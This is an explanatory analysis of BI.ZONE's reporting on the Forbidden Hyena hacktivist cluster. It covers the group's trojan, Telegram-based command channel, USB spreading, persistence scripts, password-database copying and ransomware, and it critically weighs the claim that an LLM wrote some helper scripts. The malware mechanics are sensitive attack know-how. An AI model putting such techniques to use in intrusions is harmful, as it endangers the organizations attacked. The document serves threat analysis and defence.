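# Forbidden Hyena and the use of AI in attacks on Russian organizations

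## What BI.ZONE and Izvestia reported

Forbidden Hyena is the Russian cybersecurity company BI.ZONE's name for a group that has attacked Russian organizations since at least early 2025. BI.ZONE classifies its members as hacktivists, meaning attackers who claim a political motive, but they also aim to encrypt organizations' files and demand a ransom. In February 2026, BI.ZONE announced that the group had used artificial intelligence to write some of its tools. The newspaper Izvestia covered the finding the same day in an article reporting that AI-assisted attacks on Russia's critical infrastructure had nearly doubled.

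BI.ZONE's analysts found several small helper programs on a server that the group used, and judged that a large language model (LLM), a type of AI that produces text and program code on request, had written them. The company called the case rare. Its English press release, *Forbidden Hyena hacktivists use AI‑generated scripts against Russian companies* (2026), puts AI-assisted attacks at less than 1% of all attacks on Russian companies in 2025.

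### What the analysts found

The release describes three helper scripts, which are short programs in readable text that a computer carries out line by line. Two are for PowerShell, a command language for Windows. One gives the attackers lasting access to a machine, and the other installs AnyDesk, a legitimate program for operating a computer remotely. The third script is for bash, a command language common on Linux, and it downloads and starts a Sliver implant. Sliver is an open-source framework for security testing. Its implant runs on the target machine and carries out a remote operator's commands, which makes it as useful to attackers as to testers.

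BI.ZONE bases its case for AI authorship on the style of the code, including its lack of obfuscation (rewriting code to make it hard for people and security software to read).

BI.ZONE's technical report, *Forbidden Hyena adopts BlackReaperRAT in AI‑powered campaigns*, describes at length the larger pieces of malware used alongside these scripts. In December 2025, the company's analysts identified archive files that the group was distributing, which led them to BlackReaperRAT, a previously undocumented remote access trojan (RAT). A RAT lets an attacker control a computer covertly. In January 2026, the analysts found a new version of the group's ransomware, malware that encrypts files so that the attackers can demand payment. The attackers had renamed it from Blackout Locker to Milkyway. They also had a Linux program that encrypts files and leaves no ransom note. BI.ZONE says it acts as a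 wiper, malware that makes files unrecoverable, because victims have nobody to pay for their files' return.

According to the release, the scripts were on the group's command server, a computer from which attackers control infected machines or distribute their tools. Their presence there shows that the group had them ready to use. BI.ZONE does not report recovering any of the AI-written scripts from a victim's computer or say when they appeared on the server, so it is unclear how often the group ran them or against whom.

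### The order of publication

On 27 February 2026, Izvestia published *Новый код* ("New code"), which drew on BI.ZONE and on specialists at Kaspersky, Bastion, Solar and MD Audit. BI.ZONE released its own announcement in Russian the same day, and the technology news site CNews carried it as *BI.Zone*. On 3 March, the Russian magazine Xakep explained how the trojan arrives, how it survives a restart and where it gets its commands. The English release followed on 12 March and is close to a translation of the February announcement.

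The English technical report is undated. It covers activity in December 2025 and January 2026, and its details closely match those in Xakep, so BI.ZONE had probably published a Russian version by 3 March.

All of these texts rely on one team's analysis for what they say about Forbidden Hyena, so the agreement between Izvestia, CNews and Xakep adds nothing to the evidence.

### Who BI.ZONE is

Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, set up BI.ZONE as a subsidiary in 2016. BI.ZONE (2016) announced that it would analyse cyber threats and handle the bank's own security, and quoted Stanislav Kuznetsov, a deputy chairman of Sberbank's executive board, as saying that its purpose was to detect threats and intrusion attempts and to audit the bank's systems. BI.ZONE's current *About us* page does not mention ownership, but CNews' *Сбер*, a company profile current to June 2026, still lists BI.ZONE under Sber,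 the bank's present brand. The Russian state is Sber's main shareholder, through the Finance Ministry, as the state news agency TASS reported in February 2026.

BI.ZONE long ago expanded beyond protecting one bank, and now claims more than 900 clients and 1,800 completed projects. BI.ZONE's *Products and services* lists incident response, round-the-clock monitoring, protection against attacks that flood a site with traffic, penetration testing and simulated attacks on a client's business. The company also sells software that monitors individual computers for intrusions, and a subscription portal with intelligence about attackers. According to CNews, some of its products are state-certified for use in government information systems and critical infrastructure, and several public bodies, including the digital ministry, run their bug-hunting programmes on its platform.

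BI.ZONE, which described the attacks on Russian agencies, also sells protection to such agencies, and the largest owner of its parent company is the Russian state, which the hacktivists oppose. This does not make its findings wrong. A security company with hundreds of Russian clients is well placed to see such attacks, and the technical report gives file checksums and server addresses that other analysts can look up. State ownership is more of a reason for caution about how BI.ZONE characterizes the attackers and their motives, because outsiders cannot check those judgements as easily.

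BI.ZONE's commercial interest bears more directly on the AI claim. The company ends the technical report by recommending its own intelligence portal. In April 2026, it said that a key task for the year was to turn some of its products into systems that AI agents run with a high degree of autonomy, according to CNews' *BI.Zone озвучила планы по развитию продуктового портфеля* (2026). A company with that plan stands to gain if customers worry about attackers using AI. Yet BI.ZONE's announcement about Forbidden Hyena describes such cases as rare, and Oleg Skulkin, the head of BI.ZONE Threat Intelligence, calls the AI solutions available to attackers "quite standard and primitive". These statements go against the company's interest, which makes them somewhat more credible. In the same quotation, Skulkin also forecasts that such attacks will become more frequent and more sophisticated, which serves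 that interest.

### What the name means

"Forbidden Hyena" is BI.ZONE's label, and nothing in its texts suggests that the attackers use it. *Threat Zone 2025* (2025), BI.ZONE's annual survey of attacks in Russia and neighbouring countries, uses "Wolf" for groups seeking money (such as Bloody Wolf), "Werewolf" for spies (Paper Werewolf) and "Hyena" for hacktivists (Rainbow Hyena).

BI.ZONE's *A striking resemblance* explains that the company at first had only two categories, Werewolves for state-sponsored groups and Wolves for all others. It says the company later split off the Hyenas, and the group called Twelfth Wolf became Twelfth Hyena. The meanings of the animal names are specific to BI.ZONE's system. The American firm CrowdStrike, for example, uses Wolf for groups from Turkey, according to a list compiled by Infosecurity Europe.

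The word "Hyena" in the name reflects what BI.ZONE's analysts currently think the attackers want, so it can change. On its *Technical articles* page, the company says it revised the motives of a cluster called Insolent Hyena after new data pointed to espionage, and in BI.ZONE's *News* the group appears as Insolent Werewolf.

The Hyena label fits Forbidden Hyena a little imperfectly, because a group that encrypts files and demands payment behaves much like a Wolf. BI.ZONE sees this as part of a wider pattern. Its *Hacktivist attacks surge as motives grow murkier* had already discussed mixed motives among hacktivists. According to the March release, ideology-driven attacks fell from 20% of the total in the first half of 2025 to 12% in the second, while hacktivists increasingly combined such attacks with extortion. The release does not explain how the company counts attacks that are both political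 and for profit. If it does not count them as ideological, some of the fall may be due to how attacks were classified.

BI.ZONE also calls Forbidden Hyena a "cluster", meaning a set of attacks that analysts group together because the tools, servers and methods overlap. The people behind a cluster may be unknown. They may be one team or several, and two clusters may turn out to be the same people. For example, Gambling Hyena and Twelfth Hyena both tended to attack government bodies, used the same wiper and ransomware from the same publicly available construction kit, and published their victims' names on Telegram channels with similar styles. BI.ZONE concluded that the two might share members or an organizer, but it had too little data to be sure and kept tracking them as separate clusters. The same uncertainty applies to Forbidden Hyena where this text calls it "the group".

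According to BI.ZONE's release, Forbidden Hyena mainly targets Russian government agencies and organizations in healthcare, energy, engineering, retail and utilities. The company does not name victims or say how many attacks there were, either in total or by sector. A hospital or power company can use the list to judge whether such attackers might be interested in it, but not to estimate how likely an attack is.

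### How the wording changed

The claim about AI reads differently from text to text. The Russian phrases are in translation here.

| Text | What it attributes to AI |
|---|---|
| BI.ZONE, technical report | "some of the discovered samples contain signs of AI‑generated code" |
| CNews, carrying BI.ZONE's Russian announcement | scripts "with clear signs of AI generation" |
| BI.ZONE, English release | scripts "obviously generated by AI" |
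| Izvestia, body of the article | scripts "with signs of their generation by AI" |
| Izvestia, opening of the article | "malicious programs that provide remote access to the control of devices" |

BI.ZONE expresses different degrees of certainty about the use of AI across its own publications. The technical report describes particular files as "presumably" the work of an LLM. The Russian announcement refers to clear signs of AI use, while the English release presents it as fact. The technical report is the better guide because it assesses individual files, but the phrase "AI‑powered campaigns" in its title is much stronger than anything in the text.

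Izvestia's article includes Skulkin's explanation of how his team recognized the AI-written code, but it also omits his qualifications, both the figure of under 1% and the remark about primitive tools. It instead includes a prediction from Sergei Zybnev of Bastion that most cyberattacks in 2026 will involve AI. Much of the rest covers phishing messages written by LLMs, faked voices and video, and autonomous agents that explore a victim's network, none of which BI.ZONE reports for Forbidden Hyena.

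The statistic shifts as well: the opening applies the near-doubling to critical infrastructure, while the body gives a 93% rise for Russian companies and credits it to cybersecurity companies in general. (The same percentage turns up in June in BI.ZONE's *Dark AI* (2026), there for AI-assisted targeted attacks.)

The larger discrepancy concerns what the AI made. Izvestia opens by reporting that the group uses AI to create malware for remote access, then blocks its victims' infrastructure and extorts money. Most readers will take that malware to be BlackReaperRAT, the group's main tool of control. But the article introduces the trojan separately further down, and nobody in it claims that an AI wrote it. BI.ZONE doesn't claim this in its release either, and attributes only the scripts to AI. Izvestia's sentence could still be accurate if read loosely, since a script that installs AnyDesk does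 lead to remote access. Determining whether AI wrote the group's main tool or only some of the small programs around it requires examining the tools file by file.

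## How the attack works, from the first file to encryption

BI.ZONE's analysts worked from files and servers, and the company has not published a complete record of any break-in. Any account of the full sequence is therefore a reconstruction from what each tool does. The opening steps are the best documented, because each file starts or downloads the next. BI.ZONE offers much less evidence of how the attackers get from the trojan to the tools on their servers, and then to the ransomware.

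### The archive and the loader

The attack starts with a RAR archive, a compressed file much like a ZIP. Each archive that BI.ZONE found in December 2025 held two scripts. One is a batch file, a short list of Windows commands, which starts the other. The second script is a loader, a small program that fetches further malware. It is written in VBScript, an old scripting language that comes with Windows. Neither script runs until the victim extracts the archive and opens one of them.

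The loader downloads BlackReaperRAT from the attackers' server, saves it under a random 14-character name and runs it. It also downloads a PDF from a legitimate website and opens it, so the victim has less reason to suspect an attack. After a short pause, the loader deletes itself. BI.ZONE does not mention the attackers deleting the archive or the batch file, so those may still be on the computer for investigators to find.

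The report does not describe the PDF's subject or how the archives reached people. Email is the obvious guess, but BI.ZONE's press release mentions the growing share of campaigns that begin with phishing messages only as a general trend. The technical report's table of the group's methods follows MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, but has no entry for initial access, the stage at which attackers first get in. The group may also use other routes. *From cause to cash*, a June 2026 report by the Russian security company Kaspersky on attacks with some of the same tools, describes entry mostly through vulnerable Microsoft Exchange mail servers.

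### How the trojan stays on a computer

BlackReaperRAT is also written in VBScript. Windows runs VBScript through a built-in component, so a user checking the list of running programs sees that component and no unfamiliar name. Both the loader and the trojan contain a lot of junk code that only makes the rest harder to read.

When it first runs, the trojan generates an identifier for the computer and copies itself into a folder where Windows programs keep their data. To start again after every restart, it creates two entries in the registry (the Windows settings database), a scheduled task and a copy of itself in the user's Startup folder. Removing only one of these leaves the others able to restart the trojan. The task is named "Windows Update" and runs the trojan with the rights of the operating system. Creating the task and one of the registry entries requires administrator rights, but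 the other methods work from an ordinary user's account.

Because the trojan has so many starting points, several copies could run at once. To prevent this, it writes a marker file when it starts, and any later copy that finds the file stops.

### Orders from a Telegram channel

The trojan reads its commands from the description of a Telegram channel, the short text that normally explains what the channel is about. An operator only has to edit this text to issue a new command. The trojan requests the channel's web page and searches it for the description. If the description isn't in its usual place, the trojan tries the hidden summary that websites provide for link previews. It adds a long random number to each request, apparently to get a fresh copy of the page instead of a stored one.

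BI.ZONE found five commands in the trojan. One makes it send its own identifier, the computer's name, the user's name, and the date and time to an address specified in the command. Another runs a single instruction in the Windows command interpreter. A third downloads and starts a program. The attackers most likely use this one to deliver more capable tools, because it works with any program they choose. Another updates the trojan.

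The remaining command opens a remote shell, a continuing session in which the operator can explore a machine step by step, typing instructions and seeing the results. The trojan collects these instructions from the group's own server, runs them, saves the output to a file and sends the contents back. The channel description is poorly suited to this, because every infected computer reads the same text and BI.ZONE describes no way to send a command to just one of them.

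BI.ZONE's table of techniques classes the use of Telegram as two-way communication, but in the mechanism BI.ZONE describes, Telegram carries only the commands, and the trojan sends its responses to the group's server. Blocking that server would stop the responses and the remote shell, but the trojan could still read the Telegram channel and receive a command to report to a new address.

Telegram is useful for communicating with infected machines because the connection is encrypted and leads to a well-known site, so it does not stand out in an office where people use Telegram. The attackers don't have to maintain or pay for the service, and they can change their own servers without losing contact with the machines. BI.ZONE says more attackers are now using Telegram this way.

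The more familiar method uses Telegram's bot interface, which lets programs send and receive messages. Group-IB, a cybersecurity company, describes another Windows trojan, Millenium RAT, whose operators control it this way. A bot needs a secret token, which the malware has to carry and an analyst can extract. BlackReaperRAT needs no token because it only reads a web page. But anyone who has the page's address can also read the orders, and BI.ZONE published a screenshot of the channel's description. BI.ZONE reports a single channel and no fallback. If Telegram deleted that channel, the trojan would keep running but would receive no further orders by that route.

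### Spreading by USB drive

BlackReaperRAT also copies itself to USB sticks and external disks. When someone connects one, the trojan puts hidden copies of itself and the Windows command interpreter in a folder that Windows normally reserves for its own data. It then creates a shortcut with a matching name for every file at the top level of the drive. Opening a shortcut opens the expected file and also starts the trojan.

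BI.ZONE does not report that the trojan hides the original files. If it leaves them visible, a careful user would see both the original and a shortcut for each document.

This lets the attackers get onto computers they can't reach over the network, including at a site where staff carry files between separate systems by hand. On a machine with no internet connection, the trojan could run and infect more drives, but the attackers couldn't direct it because it couldn't read the Telegram page.

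The file also contains a search function that the trojan never calls. It would search a folder for chosen words in the names or contents of text files, logs, tables, settings files, database scripts and similar files. The developer may have picked these types because people often leave passwords in them. The function is evidence of what the developer had in mind or copied from elsewhere, not of anything the trojan does to a victim.

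### The tools on the servers

Two servers held tools that could take an attacker from a trojan on one computer to control of an organization's network. BI.ZONE does not explain how its analysts connected these servers with the archives. Its list for one of the servers has 17 entries, grouped below by purpose.

| Purpose | What the server held |
|---|---|
| Remote control | Sliver implants for Windows and Linux; a program that opens a remote shell; the connection tool Netcat; a script that installs AnyDesk |
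| Lasting access | A script that creates a Windows administrator account; two scripts that keep the Linux implant running |
| Reconnaissance | PowerView, SharpView and PsMapExec, public tools for mapping a Windows network |
| Password theft | A script that copies Windows password databases |
| Routing traffic | Plink, a program for encrypted remote logins; a settings file for ProxyChains, which sends traffic through intermediate computers |
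| Encryption | An encryptor for Linux, also packed in an archive |
| Preparation | A script that installs the compiler for Go, a programming language |

The other server held only Sliver implants. One of them is identical to a file on the first server, which links the two servers. The Windows implants have the names of ordinary Windows components.

The Go compiler has no obvious use on a victim's machine, but Sliver's implants are written in Go, so the attackers may have built them on the server as well as stored them there. The script installs Go 1.25.0, which came out in August 2025, so the script was probably written then or later.

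On Linux, the attackers use a scheduled task to keep their access. One script downloads the Sliver implant and a second script, and schedules the second to run every hour. The second script checks whether the implant is running and restarts it if not, first downloading a new copy if the old one is gone. If an administrator stops the implant but doesn't find the scheduled task, the implant will restart within an hour.

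The account script does a similar job on Windows. It creates a new user with administrator rights and the right to run automated tasks. It then downloads a pair of keys for SSH, a standard method of encrypted remote login, into a hidden folder and restricts access so that only the new account and the operating system can open them. A private key stored on a machine lets that machine log in to another without a password. One plausible use is an outgoing tunnel to the attackers' server, but BI.ZONE does not state the purpose.

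AnyDesk gives the attackers a third kind of access, which is easier to use because they can see the victim's screen and control the mouse. The group's script downloads the program from its official site, installs it silently, sets a password and displays the number that identifies the computer on AnyDesk's network. An operator with the number and password can connect at any time without approval from anyone at the computer. Because the program is genuine, security software has no malicious file to detect. The shell program is cruder. It connects to the group's server and gives the attackers control of PowerShell. Attackers design such tools to make outgoing connections because firewalls usually restrict these less than incoming ones.

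Of everything on the server, the password script could help the attackers most in spreading from one compromised machine to others. Windows keeps its password databases locked while it is running, so the script has Windows take a snapshot of the disk, which is a normal backup function. It copies the databases from the snapshot, then deletes the snapshot. On an ordinary computer, this yields the scrambled passwords of local accounts. On a domain controller, the server that manages logins for a whole organization, the script also copies the central database, which holds the scrambled passwords of every employee. The attackers can try to crack these passwords on their own hardware, and in some cases can log in with the scrambled form directly. The script leaves its copies in a temporary folder, so an operator still has to fetch them.

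Hardly any of these tools would help an investigator recognize the group. In an older report on Head Mare, another group that attacks Russian companies, Kaspersky calls publicly available software typical of most hacktivists in that field, and Head Mare also uses Sliver. Forbidden Hyena's unusual tools are its small home-made scripts, several of which BI.ZONE attributes to an LLM.

### Milkyway

The Windows ransomware is meant for the end of an attack, when the intruders no longer need to stay hidden. BI.ZONE does not list Milkyway among the files on the two servers or say where its analysts found the sample. According to Kaspersky, attackers deliver the updated Blackout Locker inside another program. That program writes the ransomware to disk disguised as a data file, then changes the file's extension to an executable one and runs it.

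Milkyway looks for software that analysts use to observe malware, such as debuggers and network monitors. It raises its own privileges by duplicating an access token, the Windows record of what a program may do. It also shuts down many programs and services. Some, such as databases, the Exchange mail server, Word and Excel, keep files open, which often prevents ransomware from changing them. It also stops Windows Defender and Sophos security software, which could interfere with the attack, and the backup product Veeam and the Windows service that takes disk snapshots, which could help undo it.

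This list is longer than the one in the earlier version of the ransomware. It contains "backup" twice among the programs, and "veeam" and "backup" are repeated among the services with a capital letter. It looks as if someone added names to an existing list without checking for duplicates.

The ransomware deletes existing snapshots, which victims could otherwise use to restore files quickly, and clears the main Windows event logs, which would help investigators. It searches every drive letter from A to Z and any shared folders it can reach on other computers. One infected machine can therefore encrypt documents on a file server that never ran the malware. The ransomware encrypts files with 128-bit AES, a standard cipher that nobody can practically break without the key, and gives them the extension ".milkyway". BI.ZONE does not describe how the program stores or transmits its keys, so victims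 cannot tell from its report whether paying would recover their files.

The biggest visible change is in how the ransomware presents its demand. The earlier version put a copy of the ransom note in every folder of every drive. Milkyway saves it in only four places, including the top level of the main drive and the shared desktop, and relies on a separate program to show it in a window with the Russian title "System notification". If the note is missing, the program shows a built-in text instead. The program also waits for a password. Like the trojan, it can restart through registry entries, a scheduled task, shortcuts in the Startup folder and a second copy that runs as a Windows service.

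BI.ZONE calls the changes to the ransomware minor. Kaspersky describes an updated version from the same month with the same kind of window, and considers this screen locker the key difference. The two companies are judging different things, since the window barely affects the strength of the encryption but matters a good deal to a hospital or an office where staff can no longer use their screens.

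Kaspersky also found that entering the correct password closes the window but, apparently by mistake, leaves the scheduled task in place, so the window returns at the next login. Neither company reports that the password decrypts anything. Some of Kaspersky's samples carry a note in English and others in Russian. The built-in Russian text displays as garbled characters on computers without Cyrillic support.

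### The Linux encryptor

The Linux program starts at the top of the file system and works down through the folders, encrypting files with a 256-bit AES key. It skips the folders the operating system needs to run and certain individual files, such as the list of user accounts. The machine should therefore still start, but with most of its users' own files unreadable. When it finishes, the program deletes itself.

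The program also skips some data that a victim would care about, including the folder where common Linux database systems, such as MySQL and PostgreSQL, keep their data by default, and the folders where administrators usually attach extra disks. It ignores files with the extensions of three common compression formats, so a compressed backup could survive on the same machine. An organization with a standard database server might lose its documents and websites but keep its database. Victims can't rely on these exclusions, because the attackers could change the list in minutes, but anyone assessing the damage should check those places before assuming that everything is gone.

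BI.ZONE classes the program as a wiper in effect because it leaves no ransom note. That is true of the file on its own, but it doesn't show that the attackers meant to destroy the data permanently. They could leave a note by hand, or use Milkyway's window on the Windows machines to demand one payment for the whole network. They could restore the files or sell the key only if they kept a copy of it, and BI.ZONE doesn't discuss what happens to the key.

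The Windows and Linux programs both use the word "viper". The Linux encryptor has it in its file name and skips files with the extension ".viper", presumably to avoid encrypting the same files twice. On Windows, it appears in one of the registry entries that Milkyway's note window creates. This is weak evidence of a common author, since anyone can copy a name, but it fits BI.ZONE's view that one group uses both programs.

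The Linux program also looks unfinished. It contains functions to start itself after a reboot, stop other programs, lock users out of their home folders and delete disk snapshots, but never calls them. Unless that changes, snapshots made with Linux's volume manager would survive the program, although an intruder with full control of the machine could delete them by hand.

### From files to victims

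The technical report shows what was on the servers and what the archives, the trojan and the encryptors can do. BI.ZONE infers that the group uses all three against the same victim, one after another, and then demands a ransom. This is reasonable, because ransomware with a ransom note has few purposes other than extortion, and a trojan that can install any program is a natural way to deliver it. But the description of BlackReaperRAT does not mention Milkyway.

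The press release says that the attackers "aimed" to install the trojan and that encryption and ransom were their "ultimate goal". The Russian version that CNews carried also describes this as a plan. Izvestia presents it as fact, reporting that the attackers block their victims' systems and demand money to restore them. That may well have happened, but BI.ZONE's publications don't document it. They name no victim, give no ransom sum and don't count successful attacks.

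In its June report, Kaspersky says its analysts found several samples of BlackReaperRAT inside the breached network of a Russian organization, next to scripts for installing AnyDesk and other remote-access tools. It also reports a series of attacks on organizations in Russia in late January 2026 with the updated Blackout Locker. Attackers therefore used both the trojan and the ransomware against real targets, but Kaspersky does not describe a case in which one led to the other.

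The report doesn't name the victims either. Its most specific descriptions are "a Kazakh aviation company" and "an Egyptian hospital", and it doesn't list Blackout Locker among the tools for those two networks. It gives no ransom sum and no number of organizations that lost files or paid. Its only mention of money is a remark, given without figures, by a member of 4BID, the group to which Kaspersky attributes the January attacks, that attacking Russia is no longer profitable.

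## Which of the tools were written with AI

BI.ZONE attributes several small programs on the group's server to AI, but not the trojan or either file-encrypting program. In its technical report, it labels individual files as "presumably" written by an LLM, and in its press release, it gives three scripts as examples.

| Tool | Purpose | What BI.ZONE says about its authorship |
|---|---|---|
| Account script (PowerShell) | Creates a Windows administrator account and downloads SSH keys for it | Presumably an LLM (technical report); AI (release) |
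| AnyDesk script (PowerShell) | Installs AnyDesk and sets a password | Presumably an LLM (technical report); AI (release) |
| Go script (bash) | Installs the Go compiler | Presumably an LLM (technical report) |
| Reverse shell (Windows program) | Gives the attackers a remote command line | Presumably an LLM (technical report) |
| Script that fetches Sliver (bash) | Downloads and starts the Linux implant | AI (release) |
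| Password script (PowerShell) | Copies Windows password databases | No mention of AI in the detailed description |
| BlackReaperRAT and its loader (VBScript) | Control infected computers | No claim about AI |
| Milkyway | Encrypts files on Windows and demands payment | No claim about AI |
| Linux encryptor | Encrypts files on Linux | No claim about AI |
| Sliver, PowerView, SharpView, PsMapExec, Netcat, Plink | Remote control, mapping a network, connections | Existing public tools |

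BI.ZONE does not say which file is the script that fetches Sliver. It could be either of the two Linux scripts, the installer or the one that runs every hour. The release describes a script that downloads and launches the implant, which fits the hourly script better. The technical report's detailed descriptions of the two scripts don't mention AI, but that means little, because its descriptions of the account, AnyDesk and password scripts don't either.

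The two Linux scripts differ noticeably in style in the code that BI.ZONE printed. The hourly script has functions with descriptive names. It checks that it has administrator rights and that the programs it needs are present, prints an error message if they are missing, and limits how long a download may take. The installer is a plain list of commands. It lets every user on the machine alter the implant's file, while the hourly script sets tighter permissions on the same file. A hand-written installer and an AI-written hourly script would explain these differences well, though one person could have written both on different days.

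The reverse shell partly supports Izvestia's report that the group uses AI to create malware for remote access, since it gives the attackers a command line on the victim's computer. But the shell is basic, and BI.ZONE describes no features in it like BlackReaperRAT's Telegram channel or its ability to spread by USB drive. Xakep's article *Forbidden Hyena применяет ИИ для атак на российские компании* (2026) distinguishes the AI-written scripts from the trojan, as BI.ZONE does.

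BI.ZONE does not say whether AI was used to write the group's ransomware or its trojan, BlackReaperRAT. If AI wrote the trojan's original code, whoever added the junk code could also have removed the comments and clear names that BI.ZONE looks for as signs of AI use.

### The four signs

In the release, Oleg Skulkin lists four features of the scripts as evidence of AI authorship: debug strings, many detailed comments, readable variable names and no obfuscation. Debug strings are messages that a program prints to show its developer what it is doing. Comments are notes for human readers, which the computer ignores. He introduces the list with "among other things", so the analysts may have had further grounds.

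These features are common in code from chatbots, which tend to explain each step to a user who may not be a programmer. They are less common in malware, because an attacker who writes a tool by hand has little reason to explain it to others, and the explanations would also help investigators.

But many people who aren't attackers write code this way. System administrators routinely create accounts, install AnyDesk without prompts and install compilers. They comment their scripts so that colleagues can maintain them, and people who write online tutorials add comments so that beginners can follow. Neither group has any reason to obfuscate the code. An attacker who copied such a script and changed an address or a password would have a file with all four features. The obvious way to test this would be to search for public originals of the scripts, but BI.ZONE does not report doing so.

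Copying explains some of the files better than others. Instructions for installing Go on Linux are easy to find, and the attackers may have run the Go script only on their own server, where they had nothing to hide. The account script is more specialized, because somebody had to combine the new administrator account with the hidden SSH keys. The script describes the new account as a local administrator for SSH keys, and its default password looks like a sample from a manual. Both details would be natural in an LLM's answer, though the harmless-sounding description could also be deliberate camouflage.

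The printed code of the AnyDesk script tries two ways of setting the same password, restarts the program and then tries again. A chatbot might well add this kind of repetition after a user complained that the first version didn't work, but an impatient human might too. One of the script's variable names is an abbreviation without vowels, which isn't especially readable.

Outsiders can't use BI.ZONE's report to check the comments, because the code fragments in it contain none. BI.ZONE may have left them out to save space. To check them, other analysts would need to find the complete files using the published checksums.

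The reverse shell is harder to attribute to an LLM because it is a compiled program, meaning that its source code has been translated into instructions for the processor. Compiling removes comments and often variable names, though debug strings can remain. BI.ZONE doesn't explain why it attributes this file to an LLM, and at least one of the four signs cannot apply unless the analysts also had the source code.

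#### What the missing obfuscation shows

Forbidden Hyena obfuscated several of its other tools. BI.ZONE found junk code in the trojan and its loader, Sliver implants scrambled with a program called garble, and a Linux encryptor compressed with UPX, which makes a program harder to inspect. The group therefore knew how to disguise its tools but left the helper scripts plain, which makes the fourth sign more informative than it would be for a group that never hid anything.

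The group also had less to gain from disguising the account script than the trojan. The trojan has to get past security software on a stranger's computer with no operator present, while an attacker who already controls a machine can run the account script by hand. Garble and UPX work on compiled programs, so neither could have disguised a PowerShell or bash script. Only the trojan and its loader show that the group could obfuscate a script.

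Skulkin argues that attackers typically obfuscate tools they develop independently. If that is right, the unobfuscated code suggests that the attackers did not write these scripts from scratch, but it doesn't show whether they got them from a chatbot or a website.

### How reliable is code style as evidence?

Researchers have built many programs that try to tell AI-written code from human-written code, and some do very well on code similar to what they were trained on. The detector in *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) judges individual Python functions, which are the small building blocks of a program. Given one AI-written and one human-written function from its test data, it would rate the AI-written one as more likely to be AI-written about 96% of the time. So detection can work on short code, at least in a language for which researchers have plenty of examples.

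Detectors of AI-written code perform much worse on kinds of code they weren't trained on. In *Droid*, Orel, Paul and colleagues (2025) collected more than a million code samples written by people and by 43 AI models. They measured detectors by F1 score, which combines the share of a detector's verdicts that are right with the share of cases it finds. A perfect score is 1. A detector they trained on general-purpose software scored 0.99 on other general-purpose software but 0.54 on solutions to programming puzzles. Another, trained on puzzle solutions, scored 0.98 on puzzle solutions and 0.50 on general-purpose software.

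A larger test, *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026), gave worse results. It used two million samples from 77 models in nine programming languages. The researchers trained detectors on three languages and tested them partly on other languages and other kinds of software. The best trained detector scored 0.43, below the 0.46 for random guessing. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose LLM, scored 0.62 when asked to reason step by step, but it was tested this way on only 5% of the data.

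Neither collection includes PowerShell or bash, the languages of the scripts in BI.ZONE's case. This matters because the signs of AI authorship can differ between languages. In the training data for *Fine-Tuning Pre-Trained Code Models for AI-Generated Code Detection* (2026), AI-written code was longer than human-written code in Python, averaging 1,027 characters against 442, but shorter in Java, averaging 1,409 against 2,716.

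#### False alarms

The most relevant error for BI.ZONE's claim is a false alarm, in which a detector attributes a person's work to AI. In the *Droid* tests, two older detectors recognized only 38% and 40% of human-written code as human. The best new detector recognized 98%, but it was trained on the same collection.

*AICD Bench* found some human-written samples that every detector mistook for AI, but no AI-written sample that fooled all of them. These human samples had no consistent AI-like traits on manual review, so the detectors had apparently learned too narrow a range of human writing. Explanatory words and comment symbols often led detectors to mislabel code from unfamiliar fields as AI-written. Variable names were more reliable and were among the more useful clues across languages. This supports one of BI.ZONE's four signs and is a reason not to give comments much weight.

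*Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (Djire, 2026) tested a method similar to BI.ZONE's. The study used 18 programming problems, each with one human solution and one from each of seven AI tools. Two specialized detectors labeled almost all the code AI-written. They were still right half the time, because half the samples in each comparison were AI-written.

Djire also asked general-purpose LLMs to judge the code. GPT-5-mini was right 76% to 96% of the time, depending on which tool wrote the code. Its accuracy fell to between 43% and 77% when Djire told it to look first at comments, names, keywords and software libraries. Claude Sonnet 5 improved with the same instruction, reaching 94% on code from ChatGPT but only about 50% on code from several other tools. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were so few problems, and the seven tools are old. Still, the instruction helped one model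 and hurt the other, so comments and names are not a dependable test on their own.

#### Short and edited scripts

Very short programs contain less evidence for a detector to use. *AICD Bench* excludes anything under six lines. In *CodeVision* (2025), one of three detectors improved as the code got longer, particularly between 200 and 400 tokens (the word fragments into which language models divide text).

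Editing makes AI-written code harder to detect. *Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that existing detectors perform poorly after small changes such as new variable names, although training on altered examples helps. In *HybridCodeAuthorship*, Patterson, Wang and Faulkner (2026) mixed human-written and AI-written lines in the same Python files. The better of two leading detectors scored an F1 of 0.56 at identifying the AI-written lines, and 0.48 for larger chunks.

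Mixed authorship can also make AI's share look too large. In the four-way *AICD Bench* test, mixed samples were programs that people had written and an LLM had completed or rewritten. The strongest detector classified 58% of them as entirely AI-written. An attacker could easily have produced something similar by pasting an old script into a chatbot and asking it to fix an error. The result would have tidy comments and clear names even though a human had designed it.

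Even developers of detectors advise against relying on them alone. *LLMSniffer* (2026) warns that people whose style resembles an LLM's could be falsely accused, and that accuracy may decline as models write more like humans. BI.ZONE's analysts have advantages over these programs because they know what malware usually looks like and can examine the other files on the server. But BI.ZONE gives no error rate for their judgements, so readers cannot tell how much those advantages help.

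### How far the signs should change one's mind

An invented example shows how to weigh this evidence. Suppose all four signs appear together in 90% of AI-written scripts and 15% of human-written ones, and that before looking at the code we estimate that 20% of scripts like these are AI-written. Out of 100 scripts, AI would have written 20, and 18 of those would have the signs. People would have written the other 80, and 12 of those would have the signs. AI would therefore have written 18 of the 30 scripts with the signs, or 60%.

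This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

P(AI given the signs) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.8) = 0.6

If the starting probability of AI use is 50%, the same signs raise it to about 86%. Someone who already thought AI use likely would be right to be nearly convinced, while a more sceptical reader would be right to still have a good deal of doubt.

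The 15% figure is the most open to dispute. It might be about right for malware that attackers wrote from scratch, but it is surely too low for administrators' scripts and tutorials. If 45% of the human-written scripts that an attacker might plausibly use had all four signs, a starting probability of 20% would rise only to 33%, and one of 50% to 67%.

The four signs also shouldn't be counted as separate evidence, because a person who writes detailed comments probably also chooses clear names and doesn't obfuscate. Suppose each sign appears in 60% of human-written scripts. If the signs were independent, all four would occur together in only 13% of those scripts. If the same scripts tend to have all the signs, the true figure could be as high as 60%. Similarly, several scripts with these signs on one server may not be separate evidence, since one attacker who liked to copy tutorials could have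 written them all.

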